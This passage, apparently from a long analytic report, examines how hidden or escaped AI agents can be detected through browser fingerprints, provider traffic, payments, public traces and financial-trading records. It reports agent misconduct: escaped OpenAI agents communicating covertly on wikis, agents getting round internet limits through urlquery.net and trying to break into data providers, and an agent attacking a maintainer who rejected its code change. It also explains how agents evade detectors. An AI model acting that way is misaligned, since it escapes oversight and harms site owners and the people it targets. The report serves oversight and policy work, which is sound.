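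Choudhary and colleagues' detector worked just as well without any measure of the rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting that they had expected to find. It detected the software the agent used to control the browser, so an ordinary script using the same software might set it off, while an agent that controlled the computer in another way might not. Their bots were simulated, so they did not test whether a real script would set it off. Xu and Li used real scripts in their data, which covered 720 visits by twelve people, six kinds of script and three agents. Their four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks kept out of the training data.

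A website may also be able to tell which model is behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon. All the models used the same software to turn their decisions into clicks. A classifier trained on these traces identified the models with F1 scores ranging from 45% for the hardest model to 96% for the easiest, compared with about 7% for guessing. When the agents ran on different software, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Training on traces from both kinds of software brought F1 back to between 74% and 81%.

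### How much web traffic comes from AI agents?

How far a website can trust a detector depends on how many agents there are to detect, and the available traffic figures do not count undeclared agents. *terms.txt* (2026) gives the main measurements. The security company Imperva attributes 51% of web traffic to automated programs in 2024 and more than 53% in 2025. Cloudflare's figure for June 2026 is 57.5%. Imperva counts every request, including those between programs, while Cloudflare counts only requests for web pages, so the three figures cannot be read as a trend. Neither company's total separates AI agents from other bots, but SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributes Cloudflare's total to AI agents.

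AI bots account for a much smaller part, averaging 4.2% of page requests in Cloudflare's review of 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. Wang and colleagues cite 8.7% from the same review, probably because the two figures include different crawlers. They also cite 38.7%, once as the share of leading websites that AI bots visited in 2024 and once as a share of all traffic. Only the first description is consistent with the other figures.

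Even within AI traffic, agents are a minority. Fortune (2026) reports that crawlers gathering training data made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, according to the security company HUMAN Security. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, but it started from very little. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which covers the same HUMAN Security report, describes it as still a tiny percentage of the total. These counts include only the agents that a company recognised, so an undeclared agent that passes for a person is counted as human.

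### A million visits

Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 visits, of which 1%, or 10,000, come from undeclared agents. Its detector flags 95% of agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of human visits. It therefore catches 9,500 agent visits, misses 500, and wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 human visits. Agents account for 9,500 of the 19,400 flagged visits, or 49%, so a flagged visit is slightly more likely to come from a person than from an agent.

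The next table varies the assumptions while the detector still catches 95% of agents.

| Agents among visitors | People wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

If undeclared agents are as rare as the traffic figures suggest, an ordinary website may be closer to the second row than the first. A site that attracts agents, such as a ticket shop, may be closer to the third.

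The laboratory studies tested too few people for their perfect scores to show which row applies. A detector that wrongly flags 9% of people would still have about a one in seventeen chance of making no mistakes on Kang and colleagues' 30 volunteers. FP-Agent's test set had roughly 110 human records. Wrongly flagging none of them makes an error rate of 5% very unlikely, but 2% is still quite possible. Some of the records also came from the same student, which weakens the evidence further.

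A second check on flagged visitors could help a great deal. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 9,025 agents and only 99 people would fail both. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because somebody whose unusual way of using a computer sets off one behavioural test will probably set off the next.

### A recognised agent may still have a person behind it

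A website's operator can learn from a correct flag that software is controlling the browser, but not whether a person is directing that software, because the clicks can be the same either way.

A classifier could not have learned to recognize escaped or orphaned agents from these studies, because researchers started every agent in them. Timing data from Kang and colleagues show how hard it would be to distinguish such agents from those under a person's direction. Seven of the ChatGPT agent's 30 runs lasted about 700 seconds, with long idle periods. Kang and colleagues suggest that the agent was waiting for confirmation or reasoning at length. Only confirmation would involve a person, but a website would record the same inactivity in both cases. If an agent runs in its operator's own browser, the agent and the operator may even take turns during one visit.

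Identifying the model helps a website somewhat in finding a responsible party, because the model's developer can search its own records if it runs the model itself. But thousands of operators may use the same model, and the developer of an open-weight model has no such records. Even a signed statement of identity would not show that an AI, let alone a person, was involved in a particular visit, since a plain script can use the same signature, as Xu and Li note.

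Recognition can still change what a website owner does next. DseWiki's moderator, for example, might have contacted OpenAI instead of only deleting pages.

### How long will the signals last?

Some of the signals changed while researchers were measuring them. ChatGPT Agent's browser traits shifted during Wang and colleagues' trials, and several of the tools in Fayolle and colleagues' study changed noticeably within four months. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the same agents. Much of the evidence comes from the software that drives the browser, so an update meant only to make an agent more reliable could remove a trait that a detector relies on.

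Some operators also disguise their agents. Fayolle and colleagues found that modes sold as hard to detect often made an agent easier to recognise. But in November, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reported tests in which FP-Agent's published classifier rated disguised agents as human, although it still recognised undisguised ones as automated.

Detectors can also be updated. Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained theirs in seconds, and when they deliberately disturbed the agents' traces, retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. Obtaining correctly labelled examples takes longer. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent and record its behaviour, but outsiders have no labelled recordings of an agent that a hidden operator built for private use. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether their classifier could detect a model missing from its training data. It usually beat chance,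 often by a modest margin. It did worse than chance for Seed-2.0-Lite on three of the four sets of tasks, although that model was among the easiest to identify when the training data included it.

### People whom the detector gets wrong

Some people are probably more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), a study of contradictory browser traits, found a low rate of false flags among real users and identified some that privacy tools could cause. Users of assistive software may have a similar problem. People who rely on screen readers, which read pages aloud, often use the keyboard and hardly move the mouse. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once. FP-Agent's classifier learned to associate traits like these with agents.

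The fingerprinting studies were not designed to measure this effect. Choudhary and colleagues took their human data from more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved visual CAPTCHAs with a mouse, so the data almost certainly include no blind people.

A detector's average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose that 1% of the 990,000 people in the earlier example, or 9,900, use assistive software, and that the detector wrongly flags half of them. If it wrongly flags only one in 200 of everyone else, its overall error rate is still about 1%, but about half of the people it wrongly flags use assistive software.

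*FP-Inconsistent* suggests giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, which is less drastic but still affects some of the same people. In a survey from 2023–24, screen-reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web, according to Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025). Newer systems score visitors in the background and show most of them no puzzle. But the Luxembourg government's *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025) warns that a visitor with a doubtful score may still face an inaccessible puzzle or a block. It asks all websites to check that they do not systematically shut out disabled people.

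New Zealand government guidance suggests offering low-scoring visitors an email check or a second login step, both of which a site can make fully accessible. An agent with its own mailbox can also pass an email check, so this option is more useful for preserving disabled people's access than for blocking agents.

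## Can hidden agents be found through computing services, payments and public traces?

A website can observe an agent only while it visits. But the agent also needs a model, a computer to run on, accounts to act through and usually money. Somebody keeps records of most of these.

| What the agent uses | Who holds the records | Can an authority obtain them? |
|---|---|---|
| A model run by an inference provider | The provider: account, bills and often the text sent and received | Usually, by legal order, but some business customers can switch off storage of the text |
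| An open-weight model on the operator's own machine | The operator | Only by finding the machine |
| A rented computer | The cloud company: account, bills and connections | Usually, by legal order in the right country |
| Accounts on websites | Each website: email and network addresses | Usually, though small sites may keep little |
| Money at a bank or cryptocurrency exchange | The bank or exchange: customer's identity and payments | Usually |
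| Money in a wallet the operator or agent controls | Everyone, because the blockchain is public | Yes, but without a name |

An authority can use most of these records only if it already knows which account to ask about. For example, a court can order a cloud company to name the customer behind a server, but the authority must first know which server to ask about. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues write in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) that regulators lack the standing access to private records that a wider search would need. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily.

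### Twelve possible traces

Bollinger and colleagues asked whether outsiders could detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and investigation using public sources. They then listed 12 traces such a system might leave and rated each on how feasible it is to detect and how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
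|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users that show an AI disobeying or manipulating | High | High |
| Far more work than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low; high with regulatory access | High |
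| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code collections, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security standing of companies that supply agents | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits, such as favourite domain names or turns of phrase | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
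| Activity without breaks or at inhuman speed | Medium | Low |

These ratings are expert judgement, not test results. The chapter on behaviour draws on three interviews, and the chapter on infrastructure draws on four. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check their framework against real incidents because nobody had confirmed any. Their paper is dated 23 June 2026, the day after the agents on DseWiki had almost stopped, when hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about them. The disclosures that summer were the framework's first test.

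### Watching the inference providers

The paper's preferred way to find hidden agents is to monitor traffic to inference providers. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, said that a leading model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised processors, and some designs need 72 or more, so only a few companies can run one. An agent that depends on such a model has to send a request to one of those companies for every step of its reasoning, even if it imitates a person perfectly on a website. The director called monitoring these connections "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

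According to the paper's summary, this method needs no privileged access. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method as close to signals intelligence, the interception of communications. When a rented server contacts an inference provider, the server's host, the provider and the network companies in between can see the connection, but a volunteer at home cannot. An employer can watch its own network, but a search across the internet would need the help of providers, network companies or a state.

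Anyone monitoring traffic must also decide which connections matter. Bollinger and colleagues concede that heavy traffic alone is weak evidence of a hidden agent, because so much ordinary software now uses AI models. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied the related problem of finding agents that employees run on office computers without permission. They note that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. On one workstation, they ran 12 artificial agents alongside harmless programs five times. Two rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks whether the program is contacting a known AI service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs.

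Even with access to the computer itself, the detector could miss an agent because of timing. When a provider shared its network with other companies, the detector could identify the provider for only one to five minutes after the computer had looked up the provider's name. A single scan caught an intermittent agent about one time in three. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would catch such an agent about 96% of the time, but an agent that is regularly idle when the scan runs could go unnoticed for much longer.

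Many agents also reach a model through an intermediary. Canale and Soulis describe cloud platforms that resell access, aggregators that offer hundreds of models through one account, and relays that pass requests on under an unrelated name. The provider may then know only the intermediary's identity, so an investigator needs records from both companies, which may be in different countries.

The 2026 cases also show that having the recommended traffic records may not be enough. OpenAI developed and operated the agents on DseWiki and provided their inference, so outsiders had no separate customer's traffic to watch. OpenAI already had those records, but its staff still misjudged the warning signs. A second group reading the same data might have helped more than extra traffic records.

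### When there is no provider

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that an agent leaves almost no traces visible from outside when its operator runs an open-weight model on a home machine. No company bills for the model or logs its requests, and the agent's web visits can look like its operator's.

Several interviewees were not very worried about this. One said that models running on hardware worth less than $5,000 are "really not that smart", and that memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which pushes users towards the cloud. But this depends on the prices and models of the time, and it does not apply to operators with more money. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model on its own computers to investigate a break-in to its systems. A modest model is also enough for some harms, such as flooding a forum with posts.

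Local models can also have the weakest safety limits. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of open-weight models that people had altered to remove these limits. The altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

Many operators who want to run a strong open-weight model will rent processors from a cloud company. The company then knows who is paying and how heavily they use the processors, but usually not what the model is doing. Cloud companies could close some of this gap by verifying customers' identities before renting to them, much as banks do before opening accounts.

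Once a trace has led investigators to a server, a customer check gives them a name. It does not show whether the server is running an agent or whether anyone is directing that agent. If the agent is orphaned, the named customer may have died, but the cloud company can still switch off the server. An escaped agent may be using someone else's account, as OpenAI's agents used the Modal customer's application, and the check would then identify a bystander. Customer checks are most useful against a hidden operator who rents a computer in their own name.

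### Following the money

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce five million tokens (word fragments) a day, at a cost of about $75. Somebody would have to pay roughly $2,250 a month to keep it running at that rate.

If the payment comes from a bank account or card, investigators can ask the bank, which must verify its customers' identities. But the account may be in the name of a front company, or the card may be stolen. Cryptocurrency exchanges, which swap digital coins for ordinary money, have similar duties in many countries. In the United States, 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, classed "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not "users", according to Allen and colleagues. Someone who only holds and spends coins is a user, and nobody has to register a wallet.

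A typical public blockchain lists the amount, time and both wallet addresses for every transfer. Suppose investigators know that an agent's wallet pays a hosting company $500 a month. They can trace the wallet's first $2,000 back to an exchange, which can tell an authority which customer withdrew the money. They can also follow $1,000 a month from the agent's wallet through a second wallet to another exchange, which may identify whoever collects the profits.

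Tracing payments may not reveal who is behind the agent if it earns cryptocurrency and spends it with sellers who don't check identity. Some currencies, such as Zcash, can also hide the details of a transfer. The hosting company may then be the only business that investigators can ask who runs the agent.

Payment tracing is a poor way to discover an agent, because a wallet's address does not show whether a person, a simple script or an AI controls it. People could follow the finances of Spore.fun's agents because the project's makers had announced that the wallets belonged to agents. Software can search a blockchain for suspicious patterns, but Allen and colleagues report that such tools work best with many labelled examples. There are few confirmed examples of wallets run by undirected agents.

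The method is more promising for self-funding agents whose makers take a share of the income, as Qu and colleagues expect most early makers to do. It would have helped little in the known OpenAI cases, because those agents ran at their developer's expense and used other people's accounts.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

People sometimes notice an AI misbehaving and post the evidence. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collects these posts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the observatory worked from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

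The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared conversation. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model scored these on a scale up to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. After merging reports of the same event and removing experiments, they had 698 incidents.

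The paper's abstract refers to 183,420 transcripts, but these are posts that the first model flagged as possibly relevant. The 698 incidents cover more than scheming, which the researchers define as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers do not want. An AI that openly disobeys can also count. Most of the incidents (516, or 74%) received the lowest passing score, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. One scored 8 and none scored 9.

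In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this. The case became known because Shambaugh wrote about it.

To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between the chosen model and the experts' combined judgement. This is good evidence that the model reads posts much as experts do. But they all judged the same posts, so their agreement is not evidence that an incident really happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that people can fake screenshots,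 though not shared conversation links, and the researchers could only filter out the less plausible screenshots.

Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, so more talk about AI misbehaviour is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Greater use of agents might explain it, but the Observatory does not know how many people were running them. If five times as many agents were at work, the risk per agent may not have changed.

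Later figures do not show a steady rise either. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the Observatory's count for July at over 300, nearly double June's. If the counting method stayed the same, June had fewer incidents than the month to 12 March. The total also depends heavily on what counts as an incident. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention.

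The Observatory can show that a behaviour known from laboratories also occurs in ordinary use, and a sudden rise in reports may justify a closer look. But it depends on somebody recognising the misbehaviour and posting about it. A hidden operator has no reason to post, and an orphaned agent no longer has a user who could, so only the people affected by such agents could report them.

### From one wiki to many sites

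Agents that write in public leave evidence even when no user reports them. Within hours of the first report on DseWiki, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave DseWiki's data to his AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that organises on the chat service Discord. The following week, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these sites had only a handful of posts, and much of the activity had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company.

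Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared the work of six investigators and groups. One investigator counted 18 previously unreported sites and one group counted 23. Everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that there were more than ten. Many of the investigators had matched usernames, identical strings of data, or questions on the same obscure subjects, such as cancer rates in Iowa.

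Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. A long string of data is unlikely to appear on two unrelated sites by chance, but many people have reason to look up cancer rates in Iowa. Once the names were public, anyone could post under them as a joke, so posts from before September are better evidence.

Bollinger and colleagues had rated recurring habits of this kind only medium for both feasibility and value, yet these habits led to more sites than any other publicly known trace. The method works only for agents related to ones already found, and only where they wrote in public. Sydney Von Arx, whose group discovered the DseWiki activity, told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

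Other evidence was in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that opens suspicious web addresses and publishes what it finds. Agents had used it to get around limits on their internet access. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, traced this activity back to at least 6 March, with weaker signs from November 2025. They published on 23 September, 201 days after the March activity, although the records were already public.

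Cable and colleagues linked some of the agents to the DseWiki group through shared targets, tactics and timing. They also found that agents that seemed to be looking up ordinary statistics had tried to break into three public data providers, including an Australian government health institute. This resembles the use of great skill for a trivial goal, one of the paper's two top-rated traces, although the attempts were few and fairly basic.

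Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of these attempts had succeeded. Eight days later, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents had entered staging environments, the test versions of websites. The researchers had spent 48 hours examining only public data. They could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data, because some records were missing or inaccessible. Settling this would require the private logs of the sites involved.

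### From a trace to a company

Volunteers found the next group of agents much sooner. From 28 September to 8 October 2026, agents made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes how Swarmchasers spotted them in urlquery.net's records. The group published a first report on 4 October, while the agents were still running. That was six days after the activity began, compared with about 95 days for outsiders to find the agents on DseWiki. Knowing where to look probably accounts for much of the difference.

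The investigators traced all 17 message inboxes they inspected to Tencent Cloud servers, according to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*. Some agents called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's model, but Eicher and colleagues think the agents were probably mistaken. An agent's own account of its identity is weak evidence, as are the usernames on DseWiki.

In their report, the investigators also hid text offering agents a data service, and some agents replied. One wrote that it was running in a restricted Tencent environment, which matched the network evidence. The offer contained false claims, which raise an ethical question and doubts about how far to trust the answers.

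Tencent then said that the activity came from tests of external models and that some agents had browsed in unintended ways. It reported no confirmed intrusion. Public traces had led investigators to the cloud host, which explained what the agents were for, but outsiders still could not tell which model powered the agents, and the remaining evidence was in private records.

Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, recommend recording where an agent came from, what it was allowed to do and the circumstances in which it acted, in a form investigators can follow across systems. Such records could have linked the host, the operator and the developer in the Tencent case. But companies and operators would have to keep them honestly, and a hidden operator would have good reason not to.

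### Who should be allowed to look?

Inference and cloud providers are best placed to investigate a suspicious account and can also cut it off. Sharing evidence can help a great deal, as it did when Hugging Face and OpenAI compared theirs in July. Companies have little incentive to share such data voluntarily, so Bollinger and colleagues want regulators to be able to require it.

The main objection to searching providers' logs for agents without human direction is privacy. An agent may read its owner's email, book medical appointments and pay bills, so the logs can reveal much of that person's life. Searching everyone's logs would also expose people whose agents are working normally.

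Supporters of monitoring can reply that it need not start with content. Canale and Soulis' detector never reads what an employee writes, and it notifies the employee when it finds an agent. But timing, bills and connections rarely show whether an agent has escaped or is just busy, so somebody may eventually have to read the logs. Suppose a provider has a million agent accounts, ten of them running escaped or orphaned agents, and an automatic check wrongly flags one normal account in a thousand. Even if the check catches all ten, it also flags about 1,000 innocent customers. The provider might briefly review the flagged accounts itself, but giving all those logs to a government would be much more intrusive.

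Public records raise the same problem on a smaller scale. DseWiki's log of network addresses exposed visits by OpenAI's employees, but it also exposes visits by ordinary readers. When collusion.wiki released the data for *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, it left out legitimate human traffic and tried to remove personal information.

A central monitoring body would create further risks. Bollinger and colleagues expect spies to target its data and warn that publishing detection methods helps people design agents that avoid detection. They suggest publishing general methods and limiting the details to trusted specialists. But Wiedermann-Möller could start his search within hours because the DseWiki data was open to everyone. Keeping such details private would make evasion harder, but it would also exclude some of the people who have found the most agents.

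Strict monitoring could also push hidden operators to switch to local models, while honest customers remain under observation. This objection applies less to escaped agents, which usually run on the model and computers their developer or operator gave them.

The evidence so far supports requiring providers to keep basic account records, respond quickly when a trace leads to one of their customers, and compare evidence with victims. The case for letting governments scan everyone's AI traffic is much weaker. No known case from 2026 began with such a scan, and OpenAI missed its own agents despite having far more data than a government would see.

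## What do financial regulators see when an AI agent trades?

Financial regulators already receive detailed records of trading, whereas governments would need new powers to search everyone's AI traffic. In the United States, almost every order for a listed stock or option goes into a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, with a code for the customer behind it. A regulator can therefore usually find out whose account an order came from, but it is much harder to tell whether the account holder or an AI agent chose the trade.

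### One order, step by step

On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to its stock-trading service. SiliconANGLE describes Robinhood as one of the first mainstream consumer finance brands to allow this officially, so that developers no longer had to scrape its app or use unofficial connections.

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer opens a separate "Agentic" account, puts money in it and connects an agent such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. The agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the Agentic account.

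One of Robinhood's sample instructions for an agent is to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Suppose a customer gives that instruction to an outside agent in June, and the stock falls in August.

If the AI company keeps the conversation, it has the fullest record of the agent's activity: the customer's instruction, the agent's steps and the request the agent sent to Robinhood. But AI companies do not routinely report any of this to a securities regulator. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the broker does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents, and the AI provider's terms govern any data the customer shares with it.

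Robinhood then receives a request to place an order. Its *Trading with your agent* lists the tools an agent can call, including separate ones for simulating, placing and cancelling an order. Robinhood knows which customer authorised the connection, which account the order belongs to and when the order arrived. A program that connects through MCP also normally gives its name and version, but Robinhood has to rely on the program to report these accurately, and they don't necessarily identify the model.

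Robinhood can tell that an agent submitted the order, but it may not be able to tell whether the customer or the agent chose the trade. The customer could have approved it in the AI company's app a moment earlier or could have been asleep.

The order may never reach an exchange. Robinhood has long sent most of its customers' stock orders to wholesalers, large trading firms that fill many retail orders themselves. The wholesaler sees the order's terms and which broker sent it, which is all the information it needs to fill the order.

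The broker and the other firms that handle an order report it to the Consolidated Audit Trail. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 613, which created the database, requires codes for the customer and each firm, the time and terms of the order, and any later change, cancellation or trade. Since 2025 the SEC has let brokers leave out most individuals' names and addresses, so an investigator who needs a name may have to ask the broker. The database also shows whether a firm received an order manually, for example by telephone, but this does not distinguish an agent from a person using a trading app, because both send orders electronically.

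| Who keeps the record | What it identifies | Does it show that an AI agent decided? |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its user, the instruction, the agent's request | Usually, if the company keeps the conversation |
| Robinhood | Customer, Agentic account, connection | Only that an agent submitted the order |
| Wholesaler or exchange | Broker and order terms | No |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Customer, account and each firm | No |

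Rule 613 comes close to requiring a record of who made the trading decision. It treats both the account holder and any other person from whom the broker may accept trading instructions as customers. If a son trades for his elderly mother, the record should identify both. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and Robinhood tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs, even when the agent places the order. The record therefore shows only the account holder.

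### The separate account as a clue

The fixed rule in the example leaves the agent little to decide. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies, which leaves the choice of stocks to the agent. Orders from the two instructions would look alike in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

Still, Robinhood's use of separate accounts could help regulators a great deal. The database has a code for each trading account as well as each customer. If the SEC asked Robinhood for the codes of all its Agentic accounts, it could extract their orders from data it already has. But it would not know which trades a person had approved.

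Such a list would already be long. finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened these accounts by early October and that their agents used Robinhood's tools nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, but most could be price checks, so the figure is a poor measure of how often agents trade.

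The list would miss any agent that uses the broker's ordinary website through a customer's browser. The broker would see what looks like a customer logging in from home and clicking "buy". Robinhood's official connection gives customers a good reason to declare their agents, but a broker without such a connection may have agents trading in its customers' accounts and no record of them.

An orphaned agent would also be hard to pick out. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* says that Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade. If the customer has died, nobody reads the notifications, and until someone tells the broker about the death, its records show what looks like a living customer who occasionally buys $100 of stock. An outside agent will probably stop when the subscription to the AI service lapses. But Robinhood has announced "loops", in which its own in-app agents will research and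 trade continuously or on a schedule. If orphaned, one of these agents might need only the money already in the account to keep trading.

### Algorithm labels in Europe, the United States and India

Computer programs were trading long before AI agents existed, and several regulators have tried to label the programs' orders. In the European Union, an investment firm must report each trade to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590, one field in the report identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another identifies the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. The firm gives each algorithm a code and must use it consistently.

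If a bank's own agent chose a trade, the report should contain the code that identifies the agent. The regulator would learn that an algorithm made the decision, but would have to ask the bank whether that algorithm was an AI agent or a simple, older program. It is also unclear when an agent needs a new identifying code. The regulation ties the identifier to a particular set of computer code or trading strategy, but an agent's behaviour can change when the developer updates the model or someone edits a sentence in its instructions.

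The EU report is even less useful when a customer's agent trades. The broker names the customer as the buyer and leaves the decision field empty, because the decision was not made within the firm. Other fields identify whoever decides on the customer's behalf, but they accept only the identifier of a person or a company. The execution field may hold the code of the broker's own order-routing program, which a careless reader could take to mean that an algorithm chose the trade.

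Trades that a person and an algorithm execute together are another difficulty. The firm decides, by criteria set in advance, which of them was primarily responsible and reports only that one. An employee who clicks to approve an agent's proposals fifty times an hour could be recorded as primarily responsible.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading in 2015 and withdrew it in 2020. The proposal would have required certain firms to register if they used algorithms to trade for themselves over a direct electronic connection to an exchange, and to keep their source code for inspection. A 2016 revision limited the new registration requirement to firms trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average, so somebody with an agent and a few thousand dollars would have fallen far below that threshold.

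The source code would also reveal less about an AI agent than about an ordinary trading program. An investigator can read an ordinary program's rule for selling, but an agent's decision depends on its instructions, what it has just read, and a model with billions of learned numbers, which the trading firm may not have a copy of.

CME Group, the largest US operator of futures exchanges, already requires a simpler label. Firms must mark each electronic order as either entered by a person or generated by a program. This shows that marking every order is practical. But the mark doesn't distinguish AI agents from other trading programs, and its reliability depends on the firm that fills it in.

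India has gone furthest in regulating algorithmic trading by retail customers. A circular of 4 February 2025 from its securities regulator, SEBI, requires every algorithmic order to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. Companies that supply algorithms to the public must sign up with the exchange, and a customer's program may connect only with its own key and from a fixed internet address known to the broker. Customers who write their own programs need to register them only above a speed the exchanges first set at ten orders a second. Such a customer would not need to register an AI agent that trades twice a day.

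SEBI also distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see and reproduce, from "black box" ones. An AI agent that picks stocks would seem to be a black box, since it may answer the same question differently each time. Its supplier would then have to register as a research analyst, keep a report on the algorithm and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would find this burdensome and might tell Indian customers not to use the model for trading.

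| System | What it would reveal about an agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU transaction reports | That an investment firm's own algorithm decided | Whether the algorithm is an AI; customers' agents |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | The customer and the account | The agent |
| CFTC's withdrawn regulation | Large firms that trade automatically, and their code | Small traders; the model behind an agent |
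| CME's order mark | That a program generated the order | What kind of program |
| India's identifiers | That a customer's order came from a program, and sometimes which one | The AI model; agents that use a broker's ordinary website |

Of the five systems, only India's would label stock exchange orders from a retail customer's agent, and only if the agent uses the broker's API. An agent that clicks through the website would avoid the label, whether or not anyone intended it to.

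### When many customers use the same model

Regulators may not need to know whether an AI agent chose a trade. A false rumour followed by a sale is suspicious whoever is behind it, and surveillance software can look for that pattern either way. Jonathan Hall, then an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made a related point in a November speech. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he argued that people have always delegated financial decisions to agents whose aims differ from their own, and did not call for new regulations.

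That is convincing for one agent in one account, but less so for thousands of agents that share a model. Suppose 20,000 customers have agents built on the same model, and the agents all misread the same headline and each sell $2,000 of a stock within a minute. The Consolidated Audit Trail would show $40 million of sales by 20,000 customers with no apparent connection, and nothing to indicate the cause. To find it, regulators would have to ask the brokers which accounts had agents and then ask the AI companies which model each agent had used.

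The same information would help stop the sales. If the customers had panicked independently, an exchange could do little except pause trading, but if one faulty model had caused the sales, a call to its developer might be enough.

The Bank of England is studying this risk, known as herding. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told lawmakers in a letter that the Bank was running simulations and working with other countries on how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). She was responding to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that she later said agents in trading and payments could require rule changes. Simulations can suggest how much damage herding might do, but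 to check them against real markets, the Bank would need to know which trades came from agents.

### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, less than a month after Robinhood's launch, seven Democratic members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. The letter, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, contains 13 questions.

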